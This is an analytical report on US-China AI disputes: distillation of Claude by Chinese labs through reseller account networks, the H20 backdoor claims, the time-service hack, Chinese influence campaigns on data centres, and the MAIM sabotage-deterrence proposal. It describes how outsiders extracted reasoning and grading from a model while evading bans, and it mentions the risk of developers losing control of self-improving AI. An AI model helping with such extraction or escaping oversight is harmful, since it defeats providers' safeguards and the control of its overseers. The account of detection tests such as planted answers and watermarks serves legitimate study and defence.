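| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

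Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies had gone through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

The dispute reached the government in April. Two Republican congressmen introduced a sanctions bill on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memorandum known as NSTM-4 that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models, according to Asia Times. He promised to share information with American companies and to "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable, but he accused no company by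 name and announced no sanctions. Trump was due to meet President Xi in Beijing three weeks later, as The Next Web noted, so the timing suited a complaint better than a punishment.

The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusation. When American trade officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

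Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the middle of that month. On 22 July Kratsios accused the company of secretly distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

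On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. China's foreign ministry dismissed the claims as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

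*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Washington had not made the threatened listings by mid-October. Z.AI was already on the Entity List for another reason, and the November listings concerned chips. Washington was apparently holding back to avoid provoking Beijing, and the accusations may not have addressed that concern.

Anthropic's own defences seem to have achieved more. In October it stopped customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which some had done to draw out Claude's reasoning, and began to charge for some suspicious requests even if they returned nothing usable. It told customers that these and other steps had cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. One source quoted by The Business Times blamed such safeguards for part of the delay to Z.AI's next model.

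### What the exchanges can transfer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. A developer that distils its own model can train the student on all these probabilities. If the teacher gives "cold" 60 per cent and "chilly" 40 per cent, the student learns both numbers.

An outside customer usually sees only the word the teacher picked. The student then learns by reducing

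−log *q*(*y*),

where *q*(*y*) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token *y*. This penalty is zero if the student was certain of the token, and grows as the student finds it less likely. Repeated over many answers, this makes the student write more like the teacher, but it has to see many answers to learn what the full probabilities would have shown it at once.

Final answers also leave out the reasoning. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gives the student a method to copy. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers. The student writes its own answers, the teacher grades them, and training makes the student more likely to produce the kind that scored well, so it can learn from the teacher's judgement without copying its text.

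None of this gives the student's developer the teacher's weights or design, and the student must already be a capable model. By a rough calculation, little text was involved. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 750 million tokens, or about 0.005 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which it trained V3. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 65 billion tokens.

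Small amounts of another model's output can still matter a lot in the last stages of training, when a developer teaches a model particular skills. According to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

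The three American agencies went much further in September, claiming that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run. At $15 per million tokens, a common list price for Claude's answers at the time, 750 million tokens would have cost about $11,000. The omission matters only if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have had to spend to develop the same skills alone. That could be a large sum, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

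An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know how the Chinese developers work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms and data. A contributor to Just Security wants the United States to impose sanctions over distillation but accepts, probably rightly, that the public record doesn't show how central it is to any particular laboratory.

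### How much the accusers have shown

The best-supported claim in the case is that someone used many coordinated accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic runs the service and can see identical patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. It has not published the underlying logs, so outsiders have to trust its description, though it would be strange to invent such a detailed one.

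The link to particular companies is an inference, though apparently a good one. Anthropic said that technical data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to that model within 24 hours. The resellers mix traffic from different customers, so a few exchanges may belong to somebody else, which would affect the totals more than the basic finding.

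Evidence of state direction is much weaker. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which doesn't mean it ordered them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation to spread AI through industry but doesn't instruct companies to distil American models. Press coverage tended to omit this distinction. Kratsios had written about entities based in China, but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* described them as "China-backed", and The Next Web wrote that the White House had accused China itself.

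The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them came out after R1, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after that period had ended. DeepSeek kept revising both models during 2025, which may explain much of the mismatch, but the advisory should have explained it. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to use it.

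Moonshot's defence also concerned timing. Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so an employee joked that the company had trained a frontier model in 15 days, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Two weeks is too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but it might be long enough to add some of Fable's answers at the end of training. The timing is therefore better evidence against the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable than against the claim that Moonshot used Fable at all.

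DeepSeek wrote in a September 2025 paper in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it used contained many of them. Similar wording in two models' answers is therefore weak evidence that one was distilled from the other, since it may have picked up the wording from the public internet.

The accusers compete with the companies they accuse. American businesses increasingly choose cheap Chinese models, which costs OpenAI and Anthropic sales. Anthropic had long supported export controls, and it presented its findings as another argument for them. The argument is partly sound, because a company needs good chips to train on the answers it collects. But sending questions to Claude takes hardly any computing power, so chip controls would do little to stop companies from collecting answers.

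The American companies' commercial interests don't make their accusations false, and some of what the companies did ran against those interests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. Anthropic admitted that its October defences cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate users. This suggests that Anthropic believed its own accusation, which is some evidence that the accusation is true.

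### Whether it is theft

Distillation itself is legal and very common. Anthropic and other developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Experts quoted by Shen pointed out that nobody holds copyright in an AI model's output, and called the accusation of intellectual property theft political. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems on their models' answers, so a customer who agrees to those terms and then does this may breach the contract.

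American law might go further, but the theories are untested. Just Security's article on sanctions says it is a new question whether answers that a company sells to customers can be trade secrets. The article describes the law against unauthorised computer access as a better fit, because the accused companies allegedly used false credentials to get around a ban on Chinese users. The alleged false accounts also make the American complaint more than a dispute over pricing.

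The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would settle the question for sanctions but not for the courts. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve another model by evading access controls, using fraudulent credentials, or breaking terms that forbid such training. Breaking those terms would be enough on its own, so a company could widen the offence by rewriting them. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, coordination and timing of the questions put to the model.

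The State Department would then publish a list of attackers. The president could freeze their property, and a committee would vote on adding them to the Entity List. But the department would need a victim's permission to publish its confidential information, so a Chinese company might be publicly listed on evidence that its American competitor had chosen to keep secret. In July, the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media described critics' proposals to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation and to limit the offence to systematic extraction combined with account fraud. Both changes would make the list more convincing abroad.

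Many people also find the complaint hypocritical. American developers trained their models on text from the internet, often against its owners' wishes, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Just Security's contributor replies that authors can sue in American courts, and that the case for sanctions rests on military risk, not on the companies' innocence. This is a fair answer to an American audience, but it is probably less persuasive in countries whose writers were never paid, which are among those the State Department was trying to win over.

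### The alleged backdoors in Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the H20 chip. The United States had allowed sales of the chip to resume about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and a claim it attributed to unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

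Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its security chief argued in a blog post that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. A social media account affiliated with Chinese state television still repeated the backdoor accusation, and added that the H20 chip was neither advanced nor good for the environment. These added criticisms don't concern security, but they would make sense if the aim was to discourage buyers.

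The regulator had some grounds for its fear. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would have required location checks on advanced chips, and in August Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. But the bill was not law, knowing where a chip is doesn't allow anyone to switch it off, and the trackers were not part of the chips' design.

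China could have tested its suspicion. Its companies had bought H20s in very large numbers, so government engineers could take some apart and record what they sent over a network. The regulator has apparently never published a test result. It asked Nvidia to prove that its chips were safe, which is close to impossible because nobody can check every function of a chip with tens of billions of transistors. China had the easier task, since finding one working backdoor would have proved the accusation.

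Huawei had faced the same problem. American officials said for years that it could spy through its equipment, but they did not publish an example that satisfied sceptics. In Britain, Huawei paid for a centre where security-cleared staff examined its source code under the oversight of British intelligence. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious flaws in Huawei's engineering, but the British cyber security agency did not attribute them to Chinese state interference.

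### The attack on China's time service

The National Time Service Center in Xi'an generates China's standard time, which phone networks, banks, power grids and satellites use to stay synchronised. On 19 October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the center. The accusation came ten days after China announced its strictest rare earth controls and eleven days before the truce in Busan.

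According to the ministry, the NSA first broke into employees' phones in March 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service. From April 2023 it used stolen passwords to get into the centre's computers. Between August 2023 and June 2024 it allegedly used 42 hacking tools against the internal network and tried to reach the high-precision timing system so that it could disable it later.

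This time China's computer emergency response team published a report with technical evidence, including dates, network addresses and descriptions of the tools. The team compared one tool with DanderSpritz, an NSA program that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. It also linked the phone attacks to a campaign against iPhones that the Russian security firm Kaspersky had described in 2023 without saying who was responsible. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the accusation. The American embassy in Beijing replied that China was the most active cyber threat to American networks, which may be true but doesn't address what happened in Xi'an.

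The accusation that the NSA broke in is plausible. Spying on foreign institutions is the agency's job, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that it had once got into Huawei's servers. But the published evidence can't prove the accusation, because anyone has been able to study and imitate DanderSpritz since 2017, and hackers routinely rent servers in other countries. The claim about disabling the time system is even weaker, because an intruder who only wants information may move through a network in much the same way as one who is planning sabotage. Western governments have made the same inference about Chinese hackers in American power and water systems, but their claim has more support because several of them examined the evidence and agreed.

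### What would convince an outsider

An accusation is more credible if someone with no stake in it can check the evidence. Iran's accusers could point to a site and ask international inspectors to visit it. No international inspectors exist for AI models or chips. But distillation is easier to check than most covert acts, because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights.

An American company could plant false answers and later look for them in a suspect's model. Suppose it invents 100 questions that have no real answer, each with ten equally plausible replies. It picks one reply to each question at random and gives it only to the suspected accounts. A model that had never seen these replies would match about 10 of them by luck, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. If the suspect's model matched 40, chance could not explain it. Researchers at Meta showed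 in 2024 that something similar works with watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in a model's wording. A model trained on the watermarked text picks up these patterns.

A negative test result would not clear a developer, because one that filters its data well might have removed the planted answers. A positive result would prove that the answers had reached the model, but it would not show how much the model had gained or whether anyone in Beijing had approved.

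Where no such test is possible, outsiders can ask whether the dates fit, whether the accuser has ruled out other explanations, and who else has seen the evidence. They can give more weight to the judgment of a government or company that would have preferred a different answer. They can also compare the wording of the charge with the evidence behind it. Anthropic's account of its own traffic does fairly well by these measures, while the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development and the charge against the H20 do badly. The accusation over the time service falls in between, because China published details that other experts can examine but drew a conclusion about sabotage that those details don't support.

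The accusation against Moonshot would be easier to settle than most because K3's weights are public. Axios reported that the British and American government AI testing institutes had already jointly examined the model's hacking abilities in July. The institutes could also test it for planted or watermarked answers, if Anthropic had given any to the accounts it suspected.

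## Covert influence on the American data centre debate, 2025–2026

Chinese AI developers are short of computing power, so China stands to gain if the United States builds fewer data centres. In 2025 and 2026, people in China ran fake accounts that complained about American technology policy, including data centres. American politicians and investors have since blamed China for much of the opposition to data centres, although hardly anyone saw the fake accounts' posts.

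### The two campaigns that OpenAI found

In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts that the company had banned. ("PRC" stands for the People's Republic of China.) The operators of the first group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments that would appear to come from Americans blaming data centres for their electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in future. Accounts on X, most likely fake, posted the results next to links to genuine news articles.

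The influence operators lied about who they were, but their complaint about electricity bills had a real basis. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) cites an analysis of 130 power line projects, approved in seven states in 2024, whose only purpose was to connect data centres. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95 per cent of that went into charges that all electricity customers pay.

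They also asked ChatGPT to write insults against Chinese dissidents abroad and used it to edit reports on their own work. One report, about Facebook, recommended giving each fake account a believable daily life, keeping backup accounts, and combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements. The team was therefore planning a more ambitious operation than the one OpenAI described seeing on X.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not President Xi. OpenAI connected this group to X accounts that had claimed since late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI calls these claims entirely false. A company would probably deny a leak in any case, but the accounts were new, had few or no followers, and told variations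 of the same story.

### Who was behind the accounts

| OpenAI's conclusion | Evidence it published | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups probably operated from China | Prompts in Simplified Chinese; use of VPNs, which hide a user's location | Little, given what the operators wrote about their work |
| A private company working for provincial governments probably ran "Data Center Bandwagon" | Work reports that the operators gave to ChatGPT | The names of the company and its clients; who chose the topic |
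| "Tech and Tariffs" probably served the Communist Party's interests | Police terminology; one user's description of the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters | Which institution the operators worked for |
| The accounts that alleged a data leak probably belonged to the same network | They reposted "Tech and Tariffs" content, and accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within hours | None of them seems to have posted text written by ChatGPT |

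There is good evidence that the operators were in China, but weaker evidence that the government directed them. A provincial client may have ordered posts about data centres, or a contractor may have picked a popular topic to fill a quota. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, does not clearly separate the operators' location from government direction. OpenAI wrote that operators from China were testing messages against AI infrastructure, but the brief says Beijing was testing them.

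Andy Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* also cites Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and thinks that a Chinese government serious about covertly shaping this debate would probably not have used an American company's product. This is a reason to doubt a high-level operation, but a contractor in a hurry might well use whatever tool writes the best English.

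### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated the activity with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined the company, proposed in 2020. The scale has six categories, which depend on how far a message travels from the accounts that first posted it:

- In Category One, it stays on one platform and within one community.
- In Category Two, it either reaches several communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them.
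- In Category Three, it spreads among several communities on several platforms.
- In Category Four, mainstream media repeat it.
- In Category Five, celebrities or other prominent people repeat it.
- In Category Six, it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence.

OpenAI chose Category One because it saw activity only on X, and most of the posts got little or no response. This rating may be slightly too low for "Data Center Bandwagon", since OpenAI writes elsewhere that the group's content appeared on multiple platforms, which would make it Category Two even without an audience. The scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether it persuades people, though it can only persuade those who see it.

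OpenAI has a large stake in the debate. It is building data centres with partners under the name Stargate. Fortune (2026) reported that the planning commission and board of Saline Township, Michigan, both voted against one of them, but the developer and the landowners sued, the township settled, and work began. OpenAI would benefit if people thought such opposition was foreign, so its admission that the campaign failed is more convincing than its warnings that the campaign was significant.

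### The 200 accounts on X

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese "bot farm" of about 200,000 fake accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. Axios reported the finding under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, which implied much more than X had claimed. X's owner, Elon Musk, depends on data centres for his AI business.

X published a few sample posts but did not list the accounts or explain how it had linked them to China. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reported that the pictures in these posts had already appeared in OpenAI's report. X had therefore probably found part of the same operation, so its announcement doesn't count as a separate case.

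According to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, Linvill searched for the accounts and found at least 59, which had published 90 posts over a few days in January. None of the posts had received any likes, replies or shares.

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta criticises X for not saying how many people the 200 accounts reached or what the other 199,800 were doing. She used to study such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, when the platform gave outside researchers the data. In 2022 the platform released the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted that year's American elections. Of the 705,864 posts, 592,333 (84 per cent) had no likes. The posts about data centres were therefore unusual mainly in how much attention they got after X exposed them.

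### How American opinion changed

Heatmap, an American news outlet that covers energy and climate, has asked registered voters four times whether they would support a data centre near their home. In August 2025, 43 per cent said yes and 42 per cent said no (Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*). Opposition rose to 51 per cent in February 2026, 71 per cent in May and 75 per cent in August. In the May poll of 4,118 voters, more than half held data centres largely responsible for rising electricity prices (Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium*). In August 2026, opposition was about as strong in cities as in the countryside (Heatmap's *Fracking Was Never as Unpopular as Data Centers*).

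Other polls show somewhat different levels of opposition. Gallup already found 71 per cent opposed in March, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 61 per cent in June and July, up 12 points in four months. Opposition has clearly grown, though the exact speed of the change may depend on how the questions were worded.

Annenberg also found that Americans' wider views of AI had hardly changed over those months. A survey experiment described in the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* suggests that people judge a proposed landfill or warehouse on its own merits, but judge a proposed data centre by their opinion of the AI industry. Both findings are consistent with the idea that people were already uneasy about AI and that data centres gave them a practical way to act on it.

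On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77 per cent of all voters rejected the developments. More than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions, so voters in these places were probably angrier about data centres than average.

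In a poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8 per cent of opponents knew of a data centre near their home. Most of the others must have formed their opinion from what they read, watched or heard, or from their electricity bills, which leaves some room for online influence. But most of what they read, watch and hear comes from other Americans. Masley traces the popular worry about AI's use of water to articles in Bloomberg and the New York Times in May 2025, the month when Google searches for "AI water" first jumped.

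### What evidence could show a foreign contribution

Polls and ballots can't show what caused the opposition, but platforms hold some data that could help. Likes and shares don't count people who read a post without reacting, so X would need to publish how many real users saw each post.

By a rough calculation, the known posts could have had little effect. If each of the 90 posts Linvill found reached 1,000 real people, with no overlap, and one reader in a hundred turned against data centres as a result, the posts would have changed 900 minds. The United States has roughly 170 million registered voters, so the rise in opposition from 42 to 71 per cent represents about 50 million people. A few hundred new opponents could matter only if they lived in the same small town, but the posts concerned a regional power market.

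Researchers could also trace messages over time. If an image or a false claim appeared first on the fake accounts and later in a popular American video or at a council meeting, the accounts would have added something to the debate. "Data Center Bandwagon" is hard to test this way because it copied claims already in the news.

Both tests apply only to operations that someone has found. Masley concedes that the most effective Chinese campaigns may still be secret. A good covert campaign would be harder to spot than one whose accounts had no followers, so the known cases may make Chinese operators look less competent than they are.

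The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American research group, looked for links between real organisers and China, like those the Dutch security service found between opponents of the neutron bomb and Moscow. According to Masley, the institute's second report examined 21 local campaigns that involved the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party. Some of the party's leaders also lead nonprofits that have received funding from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. A New York Times investigation in 2023 found that groups in Singham's network closely followed the Chinese government's positions. Singham has denied taking instructions from any government.

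In Prince George's County, Maryland, the party trained residents to canvass and ran a petition that collected 20,000 signatures, and the county paused permits for data centres. Masley accepts that the party made a difference there. But the institute called the American opposition "real and mostly homegrown", and it did not establish that Singham funds the party, which is older than his network, or that anyone in China asked for the campaign.

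### A growing danger or thin evidence?

Those who see a growing danger rely mainly on China's motive and on evidence that someone has already tried. FDD wants Washington to sanction Chinese propaganda contractors and the officials who hire them. Republican Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of foreign actors that, he wrote, was "led by the Chinese Communist Party". In *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, accused the Communist Party of exploiting an open debate but also said there were legitimate questions about data centres.

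Their best argument is that the operators lose very little when they fail, as was true of the DRAGONBRIDGE accounts that attacked Lynas. AI can write thousands of comments in fluent English, and a team that keeps trying may eventually find a message that spreads. But this team could already produce fluent English and still lacked an audience, a problem that DiResta says most Chinese operations of the past seven years have had. It makes sense to remove the accounts without treating them as the cause of the opposition.

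Some of the larger claims are unsupported. Cotton's letter mentioned more than $2 billion in foreign-linked money for American advocacy groups. Masley traced the figure to European donors who had supported hundreds of organisations, mostly over about ten years, for climate work and many other causes. Some of these organisations later opposed data centres. Masley thinks much of the public's fear of data centres is mistaken, so he has no obvious reason to protect opponents of data centres.

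The security company Alethea published a broader study in July. It found about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, a small share of their AI coverage. It also found pro-Russian accounts that spread such stories, and anonymous Facebook pages run from Bangladesh, probably to earn advertising money.

In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Grayson Richards points out that nearly all of this material repeated the work of American journalists, often for readers outside the United States. For example, pro-Russian accounts reposted heat images that the American broadcaster PBS had already shown. Alethea told Richards that its study "does not attempt to measure impact", yet it warned in the study that such activity, if nobody stopped it, could lead to stalled permits and abandoned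 projects. Richards has the stronger argument, because research that didn't measure impact can't support a prediction of a large one.

### The accusation against Utah opponents

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, is the main backer of the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Box Elder County, Utah. In May 2026, hundreds of people protested against the county's approval of the project. On 11 May, O'Leary told the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo that his data scientists had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consulting firm that works for Democratic candidates.

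Gabrielle Finlayson, a founder of Elevate, told NPR that the firm had posted about the data centre but had no central role in the campaign against it (*The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026). O'Leary repeated the accusation in further appearances, and several Utah politicians shared it.

The accused sent O'Leary a legal demand on 5 June. On 25 June O'Leary wrote that he had no evidence linking the groups or people he had named to China or its ruling party. Bartiromo apologised on air the next day. Todd Weiler, a Republican state senator who had spread the claim, wrote that he had been "duped".

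In July the two organisations and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation, as KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News* reported. Elevate says it lost clients because of the accusation. O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab" and said that the plaintiffs had used the remarks to raise money within days. Fox says it corrected the record on every programme involved. Both defendants intend to fight the case.

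The project was unpopular despite the accusation. In June voters removed Stuart Adams, the president of the state senate, who had helped the project win quick approval. By then 26 per cent of Utah voters supported the project and 60 per cent opposed it, according to a poll in Deseret News (2026).

### How the charge works in a domestic dispute

Accusing an opponent of serving China changes the subject from water and electricity bills to loyalty. The opponent then has to prove a negative, much as Nvidia did when China demanded proof that the H20 chip had no backdoors. Even a false accusation can use up a small organisation's money and time, and it may discourage others from speaking up.

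The charge is more powerful when officials make it. Trump said of the opposition that "a big part of it is China", according to Masley, and called some communities that resist developers "China-oriented". In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign propaganda against data centres. Semafor reported that a Republican lawmaker wanted legal action against nonprofits that he said had Chinese backing. An investigation without evidence of foreign money or instructions can punish people for an opinion that most Americans share.

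That majority also limits what the accusation can achieve. In Heatmap's May poll, 55 per cent of Republicans supported a national halt to new data centres, so Republican politicians who blame China are telling many of their own voters that a foreign government fooled them. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, believes that the Chinese campaign is far larger than X reported, but he told Deseret News that developers can't tell a community "you guys have all been duped by China".

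Exaggerating the campaign also helps its operators. Their posts got almost no response on X, but national news outlets later described them in detail and members of Congress warned about them. If the contractor had to show its clients results, this coverage was probably its best evidence.

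## Sabotaging a rival's AI project: the deterrence proposal and its critics

A state could also damage a rival's AI project directly, by spoiling its work or disabling its data centres. In March 2025 three Americans argued that rival powers would threaten each other with such sabotage, and that the threat could help keep the peace. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

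### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might be able to disarm its nuclear rivals, who could not rely on its promise to hold back. The most likely route to such an advantage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research to build their successors. A lead of a few months, which means little today, could then become enormous. The developer might also lose control of what it built, so other states have reason to interfere whether they expect the project to succeed or to go wrong.

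They also have the means to sabotage a project, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but it would rather put the time and money into the race.

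The threat comes in steps, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes as an escalation ladder. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development.)

| Step | What the threatened state does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the project and looks for weaknesses | The developer finds the spies |
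| Covert sabotage | Quietly degrades training or equipment | The developer takes it for an accident |
| Open cyberattack | Disables systems and lets the developer know why | Retaliation of the same kind |
| Physical attack on AI sites | Destroys equipment or buildings | War |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets unrelated to AI | A larger war |

Starting low gives the developer several chances to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether the milder steps work.

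Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect MAIM to be stable without effort. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack, and to learn to distinguish those projects from data centres that only run consumer services. They also want developers to build in remote areas, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians, and inspections to eventually replace much of the spying. Although governments normally want important sites to be hard to attack, each side should leave its own AI projects somewhat exposed, because under MAIM a heavily protected project looks like preparation for a bid for dominance.

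MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM would strike before its rival finished the project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt but not reassuring, because sabotage delayed Iran's programme for a limited time and the dispute ended in open war.

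Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the proposal does not make clear whether it predicts what states will do or recommends it. Many of the disagreements below depend on that distinction. Rules for sabotage may reduce the harm if governments are going to sabotage each other's projects anyway, but publishing the rules could give them the idea if they are not.

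### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state can stop a dangerous project only if it recognises one. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM relies too much on counting chips, computing power and data centres. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much but are far harder to see from abroad. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed so little hardware.

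Analysts could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design altogether. Arnold adds that the work is spread over many laboratories, that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that a state afraid of sabotage has a strong reason to make its AI look worse than it is. Spying also creates suspicion, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too.

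MIRI points out that the proposed remedy is circular. It relies on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten projects it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect them. The only alternative MIRI sees is to threaten other things the rival values, which it regards as blackmail that states would resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the AI race rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would spy and guess in any case, and that deterrence at least gives them a motive to agree on verification. This is a fair reply to the claim that the problem is unique to MAIM, but it is less convincing as a defence of the doctrine, because a government that has promised to attack certain projects is more likely to act on a wrong guess than one that has not.

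### Where to draw the line

AI progress is harder to recognize than nuclear missiles in flight because it comes in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any single step would seem worth a war. Hendrycks prefers to draw the line at the intelligence recursion, when thousands of AI systems are doing fully automated research.

MIRI thinks this line comes too late and is too blurred. Once a state has systems that can automate AI research, very little separates acceptable use from a decisive advantage. AI's help to researchers also grows gradually, and Patell and Guest note that AI systems already help to develop their successors. The line therefore depends on the word "fully", and a laboratory could avoid crossing it by having people approve an occasional experiment. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to do such research, doesn't help much. A model that programs better is usually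 better at AI research too, developers can't predict exactly how capable a new model will be, and they often improve it considerably after training.

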